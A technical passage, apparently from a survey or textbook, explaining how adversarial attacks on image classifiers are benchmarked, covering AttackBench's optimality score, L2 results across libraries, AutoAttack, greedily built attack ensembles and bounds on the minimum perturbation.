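The papers that introduced these attacks disagree on which works best. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes such disagreements to differences in the models, measures, code and amount of computation used.

Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report a success rate at one ε, while papers on minimum-norm attacks report a mean or median distance. These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. Suppose attack A finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 2 on five images, and attack B finds 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A has the lower median, 0.3 against 0.4, but at ε = 0.6 A fools the classifier on only three images, while B fools it on all five.

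The papers also differed widely in how much tuning and how many restarts they allowed. Many took rival attacks from public libraries, whose code doesn't always match the original.

### How AttackBench runs the attacks

AttackBench runs every attack on the same images and models, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. Cinà and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in April 2025, a year after releasing the first version. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, counting each library's version and the original developers' code separately. The six libraries include Foolbox, TorchAttacks, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and AdvLib, which was written by Rony and Ben Ayed, who also co-wrote AttackBench.

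For L2, Cinà and colleagues ran 42 implementations on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The five CIFAR-10 models are:

- an ordinary WRN-28-10 network
- a network with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness
- a model trained to be less confident on perturbed images
- a network with an unusual activation function that hides useful gradients
- an adversarially trained model that used extra generated images

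Cinà and colleagues included the fourth model to see how attacks perform when gradients are misleading. The model has little real robustness, since attacks that don't use gradients can break it.

The ImageNet experiments used 5,000 validation images, an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. To save time, they included only nine L2 implementations, leaving out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. Across all norms, the paper reports 510 experiments on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet. These add up to 650, but the paper gives a total of 815.

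Counting passes is harder than it sounds, because each attack has its own loop and some call the model many times per step. Cinà and colleagues leave the attack code unchanged and put a wrapper around the classifier instead. For each image, the wrapper works as follows:

1. It identifies the image by a hash, a short code computed from its pixel values, and sets the pass count to zero.
2. It adds one to the count for every forward pass and every backward pass.
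3. It saves the smallest successful perturbation that the attack has tried so far.
4. Once the count reaches the limit, it gives the attack a correct prediction and a zero gradient whenever the attack calls the model.
5. When the attack finishes, the benchmark uses the saved perturbation, whatever the attack itself returns.

The fourth step lets the attack code finish without crashing, but the attack can make no further progress. The step also works when images in the same batch reach the limit at different times. The fifth step corrects a known fault in some libraries, which return the last image of a run even if an earlier one was better. Someone who calls such a library directly may get larger perturbations than the benchmark reports.

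A limit of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 steps of DDN or FMN but only about 180 of FAB, which needs two forward and nine backward passes per step with ten classes. This is consistent with the recorded counts on the certified model, where AdvLib's version of FAB averaged 360 forward and 1,618 backward passes.

Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with the default settings of its code, except Carlini–Wagner. Its defaults can require tens of thousands of steps, so they shortened its search over C to fit within the limit.

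### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks produce together. For each image, the best curve uses the smallest distance that any of them found. Let ε₀ be the value of ε at which this best curve reaches zero, which is the best distance for the hardest image. Cinà and colleagues define the score on one model as

score = (ρ(0)ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (ρ(0)ε₀ − area under the best curve).

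Both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that finds no adversarial examples leaves the accuracy at its unperturbed value, ρ(0), so its area is ρ(0)ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1. Global optimality is the average of these scores over the models for a data set.

The areas have a simple meaning. With n images, an image at distance d holds the curve up by 1/n until ε reaches d, so it adds d/n to the area. If d is larger than ε₀, or if the attack fails, the image adds ε₀/n. When the classifier starts with every image right, the area is therefore the mean distance D, with larger distances and failures counted as ε₀. Writing D* for the mean of the best distances, the score becomes

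score = 1 − (D − D*) ÷ (ε₀ − D*).

Here is an example with three images that the classifier labels correctly. Since the largest of the best distances is 1.0, ε₀ = 1.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Image 3 | 1.0 | failed | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.533 |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |

Attack A's score is (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.533) = 0.86. Attack B scores higher although it failed on the third image. The failure didn't lower its score because even the best attack needed the full distance of 1.0 on that image. The score gives little weight to images whose best distance is close to ε₀, so a reader should also check the success rate. With no limit on perturbation size, a working attack should succeed on every image.

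A score also depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. Suppose a third attack finds a distance of 0.5 for image 3 but doesn't beat the best distance for any other image. Then ε₀ falls to 0.5, and A and B both score 0.75. The benchmark can update the scores from stored distances, without rerunning old attacks. Cinà and colleagues invite developers to submit a file of results for each new attack. The project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor describes the same 102 implementations as the paper.

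Nor does a score translate directly into a percentage of extra perturbation. Rearranging the formula gives

D − D* = (1 − score) × (ε₀ − D*).

If the mean best distance is 0.5, a score of 0.93 means an average excess of 0.035 (7 per cent of that distance) when ε₀ is 1, and 0.14 (28 per cent) when ε₀ is 2.5. One unusually hard image can raise ε₀ and so make every attack look closer to the best.

### L2 results

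The table lists the five highest-scoring L2 attacks on each data set, as Cinà and colleagues report them. Scores are percentages, and pass counts are averages per image.

| Data set and attack | Success (%) | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 100 | 92.9 | 998 | 998 | 278 |
| CIFAR-10, APGD | 100 | 92.9 | 775 | 755 | 709 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted APGD | 100 | 92.2 | 522 | 482 | 642 |
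| CIFAR-10, PDGD | 99 | 91.7 | 994 | 994 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10, FMN | 99.5 | 90.8 | 998 | 998 | 275 |
| ImageNet, DDN | 100 | 98.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 336 |
| ImageNet, targeted APGD | 99.9 | 98.1 | 670 | 650 | 325 |
| ImageNet, BIM | 100 | 97.3 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,252 |
| ImageNet, FMN | 99.6 | 97.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 363 |
| ImageNet, APGD | 100 | 95.9 | 1,000 | 990 | 334 |

Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and uses the best result as its untargeted result. The basic iterative method (BIM) is an early form of PGD that starts from the original image.

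DDN ranks first or joint first on both data sets, six years after its publication. But the top five attacks are within 2.1 points of one another on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on ImageNet, and no attack leads on all five CIFAR-10 models. The ImageNet scores are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores because the best ImageNet curve comes from nine implementations instead of 42, which makes it easier to match.

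DDN's lead over FMN on ImageNet is surprising because the ALMA paper found that DDN's median perturbation after 1,000 steps was 16 to 70 per cent larger than FMN's on an ordinary ImageNet network and two robust ones. DDN's rounding to 256 levels, which matters most on ImageNet, may explain the difference. AttackBench includes an AdvLib version labelled "DDN-NQ", evidently for "no quantisation". On the certified CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues give this version a score of 88.7 and a success rate of 100 per cent, against 87.2 and 99.3 per cent for the AdvLib version without that label. Foolbox's DDN also scored 88.7, the highest score on that model. If the DDN results on ImageNet also come from code that doesn't round, that could explain much of the reversal.

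Attacks could use up to 2,000 passes, but some used far fewer, which the score does not take into account. Targeted APGD came within a point of DDN on both data sets with half as many passes on CIFAR-10 and two-thirds as many on ImageNet.

The run times are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, APGD took two and a half times as long as DDN while using fewer passes. The difference comes from the code, not the algorithm, since the original version of APGD took 709 seconds and AdvLib's version took 277 on the same model. On ImageNet, where the table gives the time for AdvLib's version, APGD was as fast as DDN. The CIFAR-10 times are also for the slowest of the five models, while the pass counts are averages over all five, so dividing the times by the pass counts doesn't give a reliable time per pass.

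### Fixed-budget attacks inside a line search

To compare APGD and BIM with DDN, Cinà and colleagues run APGD and BIM inside the doubling, halving and bisecting search over ε described earlier. If the search divides the 2,000 passes equally among its ten attempts, each attempt gets 200 passes, or about 100 steps.

Suppose an image is 0.3 from the decision boundary and APGD finds an error whenever one exists. The search tries these radii:

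| Attempt | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | success |
| 2 | 0.5 | success |
| 3 | 0.25 | failure |
| 4 | 0.375 | success |
| 5 | 0.3125 | success |
| 6 | 0.2813 | failure |
| 7 | 0.2969 | failure |
| 8 | 0.3047 | success |
| 9 | 0.3008 | success |
| 10 | 0.2988 | failure |

The result is 0.3008, or 0.3 per cent above the minimum. Ten attempts narrow the interval to 1/512, or about 0.002, for any distance between 1/512 and 1. The precision is the same across this range because each extra halving of ε to bracket a smaller distance uses one attempt but also halves the interval left to search. An error of 0.002 is negligible on a robust CIFAR-10 model with a median distance of 0.7, but on an ordinary network, where median distances are about 0.1, it is 2 per cent. The distance found can be shorter than ε because the wrapper records the actual norm of each successful perturbation.

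The search has the same weakness as Carlini–Wagner's search over C. If APGD misses an existing error at ε = 0.3125, the search tries only larger radii from then on, even though the boundary is closer. Each attempt also has only a tenth of the steps that DDN can use in a single run.

Despite this, APGD matched DDN on CIFAR-10. About 100 steps at a nearly correct radius seem to be enough for most images. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a fixed-budget attack with a line search can compete with minimum-norm attacks even when both are limited to the same number of passes.

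Cinà and colleagues report that the search greatly lengthens run time in most libraries when images are attacked in batches. After the first attempt, different images need different values of ε, and only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image. In their L∞ tests, Foolbox's BIM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282 with batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, but the two took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds with one image at a time, which confirms the cause.

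### The same attack in different code

The largest differences in the benchmark are between versions of the same attack. For L2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9 in AdvLib and 36.2 in its developers' own code. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss. (Their results table lists both versions under the score of 95.9, which contradicts the text.)

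The choice of loss can be at most part of the cause, because DDN also uses cross-entropy and had the highest score on ImageNet. The original APGD code with cross-entropy matched DDN on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein found that the loss made little difference to APGD on models trained for L2 robustness. Something about ImageNet, or another difference between the two programs, must also matter. Running each program with both losses would separate these effects.

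A similar gap in L1 has a clearer cause. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in the original code but only 25.6 in ART. By default, ART starts each APGD run from five random points, while the other two versions start from one. Restarts are usually sensible in a fixed-budget attack, but here they use up passes at the same ε, so the search runs out of passes before it reaches smaller radii.

Some implementations use more passes than they need. ART's Carlini–Wagner and the original FAB compute the gradient of the difference between two logits by computing each logit's gradient separately and subtracting. This takes two backward passes, although one backward pass from the difference would be enough. In an attack that otherwise takes one forward and one backward pass per step, the extra backward pass would reduce the number of steps within the limit from 1,000 to 666.

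DeepFool was among the lowest-scoring L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 in both versions that Cinà and colleagues list:

| Code | Success (%) | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 98.6 | 40.6 | 256 | 255 | 21 |
| DeepFool, ART | 84.9 | 32.3 | 269 | 1,341 | 318 |
| Brendel–Bethge, Foolbox | 38.3 | 30.9 | 624 | 36 | 112 |
| BIM, ART | 95.7 | 22.6 | 808 | 782 | 322 |

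DeepFool's low score is expected because it stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, leaving most of its passes unused. Foolbox's version took 21 seconds on the slowest model, about a thirteenth of DDN's time, so it could still be useful as a quick first test. ART's version took 15 times as long as Foolbox's and did worse.

The Brendel–Bethge result is not a fair test of the algorithm, because most runs never found a starting point. The attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, so any run that finds one has succeeded before its first step, yet the success rate was only 38 per cent. The average of only 36 backward passes also suggests that most runs never started, since each step along the boundary needs one. The attack did well in the tests by Brendel and colleagues and by Pintor and colleagues, who supplied suitable starting images. The gap between libraries is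 even wider for BIM, although the data differ. ART's version scored 22.6 on CIFAR-10, and Foolbox's came third on ImageNet.

Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed. The original Brendel–Bethge code stops if its initialisation fails to produce a misclassified image for every example. TorchAttacks' DeepFool can look up a class that doesn't exist when it processes a batch. Three other faults affect attacks in the L0 and L1 norms.

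TorchAttacks' APGD failed without crashing in an L∞ test on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model with batches of 128 images. It made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for a perturbation, and its success rate of 5.2 per cent must come from images the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran one image at a time, the same code did about as well as the best versions of APGD.

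The failed run also shows an error in the published scores. An attack that finds no adversarial examples should score 0 under the formula, but Cinà and colleagues give this one 66. In L1, TorchAttacks' FAB scored 61 on the same model with a success rate of 5 per cent. The benchmark must have handled some failures differently from the definition. This should hardly affect attacks that succeed on every image, such as DDN and APGD, but the score of an attack with many failures may be too high. On the certified model in L2, for instance, TorchAttacks' FAB scored 86.8 and AdvLib's 86.1, although TorchAttacks' version failed on 7.8 per cent of the images and AdvLib's on 1 per cent. The cause could be the same error or the low weight of hard images in the score.

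When a defence is tested, a reader therefore needs to know the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts, as well as the name of the attack, to judge whether a reported distance is likely to be close to the minimum.

### What the best attacks have in common

Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the high-scoring attacks share. Nearly all of these attacks either scale the gradient to a fixed length or use it only to choose the best direction within a ball of fixed size. The two methods are equivalent for L2, and both make the step length independent of the gradient's size, as in DDN. The top-ranked attack in each norm also reduced its step size during the run. Plain gradient descent was more common among the top attacks than Adam or momentum.

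These observations fit the reasoning behind DDN and FMN. But the attacks differ in many other ways, including their loss, their starting point and how they control the norm, so comparing complete attacks can't show which features produced the high scores.

Normalisation, projection and a shrinking step size do not explain all of the benchmark's rankings. BIM keeps its step size fixed, yet it scored higher than FMN and APGD on ImageNet. PDGD, which takes its steps with Adam, came fourth on CIFAR-10, although Cinà and colleagues do not list it as using normalisation or projection. They list Brendel–Bethge as using both projection and a shrinking step size, and DeepFool as using normalisation, but both attacks ended near the bottom. Those low scores are more likely due to Brendel–Bethge's failed starts and DeepFool's early stopping than to anything about their gradients.

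A controlled test would change one feature of one attack and keep the rest the same. For example, it could run DDN with a constant step length α, or with an unscaled gradient, on the same nine models. The automatic search by Floris and colleagues varies the parts of FMN to find the best combination, but it doesn't measure the effect of each part.

### Default settings, one limit and nine models

Default settings make the comparison repeatable and prevent anyone from tuning a favoured attack, but each score then reflects the developer's choice of defaults as well as the algorithm. Using defaults probably lowers some attacks' scores more than others. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, FMN gained more than DDN from tuning on most models, so its two-point deficit on CIFAR-10 might shrink or disappear if both were tuned.

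Comparing attacks only at a limit of 2,000 passes doesn't show how quickly each one improves. ALMA gains more than DDN from a longer run on most models, so DDN's lead over ALMA on CIFAR-10 might have been wider at a limit of 200 passes. The benchmark would need results at several limits to show whether it was.

Each of the five models strongly affects the average. In L1, for example, ALMA scored 97 and 96 on the ordinary and adversarially trained WRN-28-10 networks but 17 on the model that hides its gradients, which lowered ALMA's average from 84 to 70. Someone testing an ordinary or adversarially trained network would learn more from the scores on similar models than from the global ranking.

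AttackBench also leaves out MNIST, where DDN did much worse than several other attacks on models trained against L∞ perturbations. DDN's first place on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is therefore no evidence that it would be adequate on those MNIST models. The benchmark doesn't run targeted attacks or include SuperDeepFool among its 20 attacks.

Several people behind the benchmark also developed attacks in it. Rony is first author of the DDN and ALMA papers, Pintor of the FMN paper, and Cinà of the paper on σ-zero, the attack that came first in L0. Rony and Ben Ayed also wrote AdvLib, the library with many of the best versions of the attacks. The benchmark's developers therefore have an interest in the outcome, and they also know better how to implement their own attacks. The results don't show obvious favouritism, though. Croce and Hein's APGD tied with DDN on CIFAR-10, FMN came fifth there, and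 ALMA didn't reach the top five in L2 on either data set. The code is public, so other groups can rerun the comparison with their own models and settings.

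## Combining attacks under a total budget

No attack in AttackBench matched the best known distance on every image, and Cinà and colleagues suggest that combining attacks could improve robustness estimates. An attacker who runs several attacks on an image and keeps the smallest successful perturbation matches the best of them on that image. Over a data set, the combination beats each individual attack unless one attack is best on every image.

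Each extra attack takes more passes, so a fair comparison has to fix the total. Dividing that total equally among the attacks is wasteful because an attack gets a full share even if it stops improving after 100 passes or finds almost the same perturbations as another attack in the set.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper as APGD, became the standard combination. It tests a model at a single perturbation size and runs four attacks in a fixed order:

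1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, for 5,000 forward passes. This attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

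Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. Croce and Hein mix such different methods because some models withstand one attack almost completely but not the others, and because attacks that produce similar accuracies often succeed on different images.

AutoAttack uses about 9,700 passes on an image that survives all four attacks (about 200, 1,800, 2,700 and 5,000 respectively), and about 200 on an image on which the first attack succeeds. Its average number of passes per image therefore rises with the robustness of the model.

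On ordinary robust models, most of those passes fool no more images in L2. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) counted passes and successes after each stage on three CIFAR-10 models. On the most robust of them, AutoAttack had fooled 16.1 per cent of the images after the first stage and 17.2 per cent after the second, by which point it had used an average of 1,709 passes. FAB and Square Attack raised the average to 8,112 passes without fooling another image. The pattern was the same on the other two models. In Croce and Hein's own tests, targeted APGD alone produced the same accuracy as the full set of attacks on all six L2 models.

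Square Attack is still useful when a model may hide its gradients. On a fourth model, which does hide them, Melis and colleagues found that it raised the success rate from 76 to 87 per cent, though they tested that model only in L∞.

AutoAttack's fixed perturbation size is a bigger limitation for measuring distances. For L2, the standard sizes are 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. AutoAttack reports only success or failure at the chosen size, so a robustness curve requires a separate run at each size.

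### Choosing attacks by gain per pass

Liu, Peng and Tang (2023), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice of attacks at a fixed size. Their method, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per added step. An attack never adds more successes to an ensemble than it would add to part of that ensemble. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that AutoAE's ensemble reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest success rate possible with the same pool of attacks and number of steps. The guarantee applies to the model and images used to build the ensemble.

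In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied a similar greedy rule to the whole robustness curve. Their L2 pool contains DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, and APGD-min with either cross-entropy or DLR loss. Besides an ordinary run, each attack can have nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Any misclassification counts as a success. All attacks except DDN and ALMA can also have five random restarts. Each run lasts up to 500 steps (1,000 passes).

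With APGD-min's two losses counted separately, there are about 95 possible runs, which would take about 95,000 passes per image. Dividing 4,000 passes equally would give each run 42 passes, or 21 steps.

Scionis and colleagues instead build the ensemble as follows:

1. Run the whole pool on a set of training models and record the best distance after every ten passes.
2. Start with an empty ensemble.
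3. Consider raising the passes of each run to any higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
4. For each option, divide the rise in the average optimality score by the number of added passes.
5. Make the change with the highest ratio, and repeat until no option fits the budget or improves the score.

The algorithm allows a restart only if the ordinary run of the same attack is already in the ensemble, and a targeted run can't have more passes than the run for the next more likely class. Scionis and colleagues call it a heuristic. They save the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. Each larger ensemble extends the previous one, so a user can start with the smallest and resume the same runs later.

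These budgets don't include the first step, which is running the whole pool of attacks on the training models. For L2, this would take about 1.6 billion passes with 17 models and 1,000 images per model. Anyone who uses the published ensembles can skip this step.

### A greedy choice with invented numbers

Suppose attacks P, Q and R run on four images that the classifier labels correctly, with a budget of 600 passes. P and Q stop improving after 200 passes and R after 400. To keep the example short, passes come in blocks of 200. All the numbers are invented.

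The best distances from the three attacks are 0.30, 0.48, 0.60 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.595. The score is therefore (1 − mean distance) ÷ (1 − 0.595). P has the highest score per pass, so it is chosen first. The table shows the options for the second choice, with scores as percentages.

| Run | Distances on the four images | Score alone | Score with P | Gain per 100 added passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
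| P, 200 passes | 0.30, 0.50, 0.78, 1.00 | 87.7 | already included | none |
| Q, 200 passes | 0.30, 0.48, 0.82, 1.00 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 0.6 |
| R, 200 passes | 0.55, 0.75, 0.66, 1.00 | 64.2 | 95.1 | 3.7 |
| R, 400 passes | 0.50, 0.70, 0.60, 1.00 | 74.1 | 98.8 | 2.8 |

The rule selects 200 passes of R, the weakest attack on its own, because R finds a much smaller perturbation for the third image. For the last 200 passes, extending R raises the score by 3.7 points, while adding Q would raise it by 1.2. The final ensemble scores 98.8 and leaves out Q, although Q alone is almost as good as P. Running each attack for 200 passes would have scored 96.3.

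### Where the L2 passes go

The table adds up the ordinary, restarted and targeted runs of each attack in the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built for L2.

| Attack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |
| APGD-min, DLR | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| DDN, FMN and PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

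The smallest ensemble uses 2,300 passes for ordinary runs and 1,700 for restarts. The largest uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for restarts and targeted runs. Once the ordinary runs have made most of their progress, trying a new start or target improves the score more per pass than continuing them.

DDN and FMN did well in AttackBench's single-attack ranking for CIFAR-10, where DDN was joint first and FMN fifth, while ALMA was outside the top five. Like Q in the example, a strong attack gets no passes if the others already find nearly the same distances. FMN may be redundant because APGD-min uses the changing ε from FMN. DDN couldn't use restarts, and its rounding to 256 levels may also have worsened its results, since Scionis and colleagues ran the existing attacks with AdvLib's default settings.

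They don't report how each attack scores alone or how much the score drops when one is removed, so an ensemble with DDN in place of ALMA might have scored almost as well. AutoAE's L2 ensemble is very different and gives DDN 625 of its 752 steps. AutoAE's pool of candidate attacks did not include ALMA, PDGD or FMN, and it counted only successes within a norm of 0.5 on one model. An attack's contribution depends on the other attacks available and on the measure of success.

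### Results on 13 held-out models

Scionis and colleagues collected 30 robust models and set aside 13 to test the finished ensembles. The table gives optimality scores as percentages, followed by the models' accuracy at the standard L2 size. Labels beginning with C mark CIFAR-10 models, and those beginning with I mark ImageNet models. The last column is AutoAttack's average number of passes per image at the standard size.

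| Model | AutoAttack score | Score, 4,000 passes | Score, 12,000 passes | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, 4,000 passes | Accuracy, 12,000 passes | AutoAttack passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 98.06 | 99.26 | 99.78 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 6,402 |
| C4 | 97.83 | 99.03 | 99.62 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 6,983 |
| C6 | 97.19 | 98.93 | 99.69 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 6,338 |
| C10 | 96.61 | 99.17 | 99.80 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 6,473 |
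| C12 | 98.33 | 99.25 | 99.77 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 6,633 |
| C16 | 99.99 | 99.86 | 99.95 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 903 |
| C18 | 98.01 | 98.96 | 99.69 | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 5,872 |
| C19 | 97.85 | 99.06 | 99.62 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 7,006 |
| I3 | 93.67 | 96.74 | 98.42 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 2,204 |
| I6 | 96.80 | 98.69 | 99.52 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 578 |
| I8 | 96.82 | 99.02 | 99.64 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 372 |
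| I9 | 95.60 | 98.14 | 99.21 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 3,231 |
| I10 | 96.04 | 98.62 | 99.54 | 31.4 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 3,196 |

The 4,000-pass ensemble scored higher than AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. The gap was widest on I3, where AutoAttack scored 93.7, the small ensemble 96.7 and the large one 98.4. The exception was C16, a model trained to resist L0 perturbations, on which AutoAttack scored 99.99, 0.04 points higher than even the largest ensemble.

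At the standard perturbation size, AutoAttack averaged up to 7,006 passes per image on these 13 models and up to 7,566 on the full set of 30. It averaged fewer than 4,000 on six of the 13, including all five ImageNet models. But its score depends on a curve, which took runs at ten perturbation sizes. If on average half the images survive at each size, a run takes almost 5,000 passes per image and the whole curve takes more than 40,000.

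### Interpolation and the reference curve

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the standard perturbation size and at nine percentiles of the distances their own pool of attacks had found, then joined the ten accuracies with straight lines. These lines overstate AutoAttack's performance where the true curve is concave, because they lie below it, and understate its performance where the curve is convex. The curve is likely to be convex at the largest perturbations, where a few very robust images stretch it out.

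Suppose, for example, that AutoAttack finds the best distance for every image, and the hardest tenth of the images have distances from 0.6 to 1, with an average of 0.7. Linear interpolation across that range implies an average of 0.8, which adds 0.01 to the area under the curve. If the mean best distance is 0.4, AutoAttack's score falls from 100 to 98.3, an error of 1.7 points. The median gap between AutoAttack and the 4,000-pass ensemble in the table is about the same size, so interpolation could account for some of the smaller gaps.

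The reference curve raises a different concern, because it is built from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles. An ensemble from that pool must reach a score of 100 with enough passes. AutoAttack has no such guarantee, and the pool leaves out FAB and Square Attack. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which also uses a combination of attacks as its reference, warns that optimality measured this way is relative to the attacks considered.

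However, the reference has little influence on which method scores higher. On a given model, both scores are calculated by subtracting the method's area from the same number and dividing the result by the same number, so the method with the smaller area always scores higher. A better reference curve would change the percentages, but it could reverse the order only by changing ε₀, the size at which the measurement stops.

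### Accuracy at the standard sizes

Accuracy at a single perturbation size supports the same conclusion, and measuring it requires neither interpolation nor a reference curve. On all 13 models, accuracy under each of the three ensembles was equal to or lower than under AutoAttack. At 12,000 passes, it was lower by an average of 1.5 points, with I3, I9 and I10 accounting for about two-thirds of the difference. On the CIFAR-10 models other than C16, the difference was 0.4 to 1.5 points, or 4 to 15 of the 1,000 images.

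AutoAttack's average number of passes per image is low on ImageNet because it drops each image as soon as it succeeds. It used about 9,700 passes on every image it failed to fool, and on I3 the small ensemble fooled at least 35 of those images with 4,000 passes each. The low average therefore doesn't explain why classifiers have higher accuracies under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

The advantage depends on how the models were trained. None of the 13 held-out models was trained against L2 perturbations, but five in the training set were, including one also trained against L1 and L∞ perturbations. The 12,000-pass ensemble and AutoAttack gave the same accuracy on four of these five, and AutoAttack's was 0.1 points lower on the other. Across all 30 models, the ensemble gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack only on models trained against L∞ perturbations. These results provide no evidence that the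 ensemble is stronger than AutoAttack against an L2 defence tested at the standard L2 size.

The lead also does not hold in L∞, where the 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's accuracy on only five of the 13 models.

### How model rankings change with perturbation size

A full curve also changes how defences compare, since 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models move by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking as the L2 perturbation size varies.

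To avoid choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index. They take the largest distance any model achieves on each image and form a reference curve from those distances. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the reference curve. These areas equal mean distances, so an index of 74 per cent means that the model's mean distance is 74 per cent of the mean of the largest distances. The table compares the two rankings for six of the 20 models, using results from the 12,000-pass ensemble.

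| Model | Trained against | Accuracy at 0.5 (%) | Rank at 0.5 | Index (%) | Rank by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | L2 | 77.1 | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| C13 | L2 | 73.3 | 3 | 74.2 | 2 |
| C19 | L∞ | 70.3 | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C4 | L∞ | 70.1 | 6 | 58.3 | 9 |
| C8 | L1 | 62.2 | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9 | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |

C8 rises from 14th to third because the images it still classifies correctly at 0.5 tend to need much larger perturbations. C19 is 11 points more accurate than C9 at 0.5, but their curves cross at a larger perturbation size, and C9's index is slightly higher.

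The index gives every perturbation size equal weight, including sizes far above 0.5, so someone who cares only about small perturbations is better off reading the part of the curve that covers them. The index also depends on the set of models, since adding a very robust model lowers the index of all the others.

For L2, the models ranked in the same order by index at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes on both data sets, so the smallest ensemble was enough to rank them. It can also rule out a new defence early, because extra passes can only lower a model's curve. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 passes can't put it ahead.

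## How far the result can lie from the true minimum

AttackBench's reference curve also comes from attacks, so a perturbation that every attack misses doesn't affect any score. Showing how far a reported distance is from the true minimum requires other evidence.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum norm. A lower bound needs a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to some size causes an error. A simple certificate uses a bound on how fast the margin can fall. If the margin is 1 and can't fall by more than 3 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 1/3 causes an error. The true minimum is often much larger than this bound, because the margin rarely falls at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

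### Two pockets of errors

A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to mislead the attacks. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let a be the change to the image along one direction, and let the margin be

L(a) = 1 − a − 4 × max(−a − 0.2, 0).

When a is above −0.2, the unit is off and the margin is 1 − a, which reaches zero at a = 1. When a is below −0.2, the unit is on and the margin is 1.8 + 3a, which reaches zero at a = −0.6. The errors therefore form two separate regions, and the nearer one is 0.6 from the original image. But at the original image, the margin decreases only towards the farther region.

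DeepFool estimates the distance as 1 ÷ 1 = 1, steps there and stops. Carlini–Wagner converges to the same point once C is large enough. ALMA changes the weight of the misclassification term but not the direction in which the margin falls. DDN and FMN keep adjusting ε around 1, also on the wrong side. None of these attacks reaches a = −0.2, where the gradient changes sign. Extra steps only bring the result closer to 1, which is 67 per cent above the minimum.

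Checking each wrong class separately helps only if the pockets belong to different classes. A linear model with margins of 1 − a against class A and 1.8 + 3a against class B has the same two pockets. DeepFool would compare their distances, 1 and 0.6, and choose B. A run targeted at B would also find this nearer pocket. In the ReLU network, both pockets can belong to the same class, and then neither method helps.

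A different starting point can help, since any run that starts beyond −0.2 moves towards the nearer pocket. But random starts rarely move far in any one direction when an image has many pixels. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a random perturbation of norm 1 typically moves about 1/√784, or 0.036, along any given direction, and would reach −0.2 about once in 100 million tries. The odds should be better in a real network if many directions lead to the nearer pocket.

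### Exact solvers

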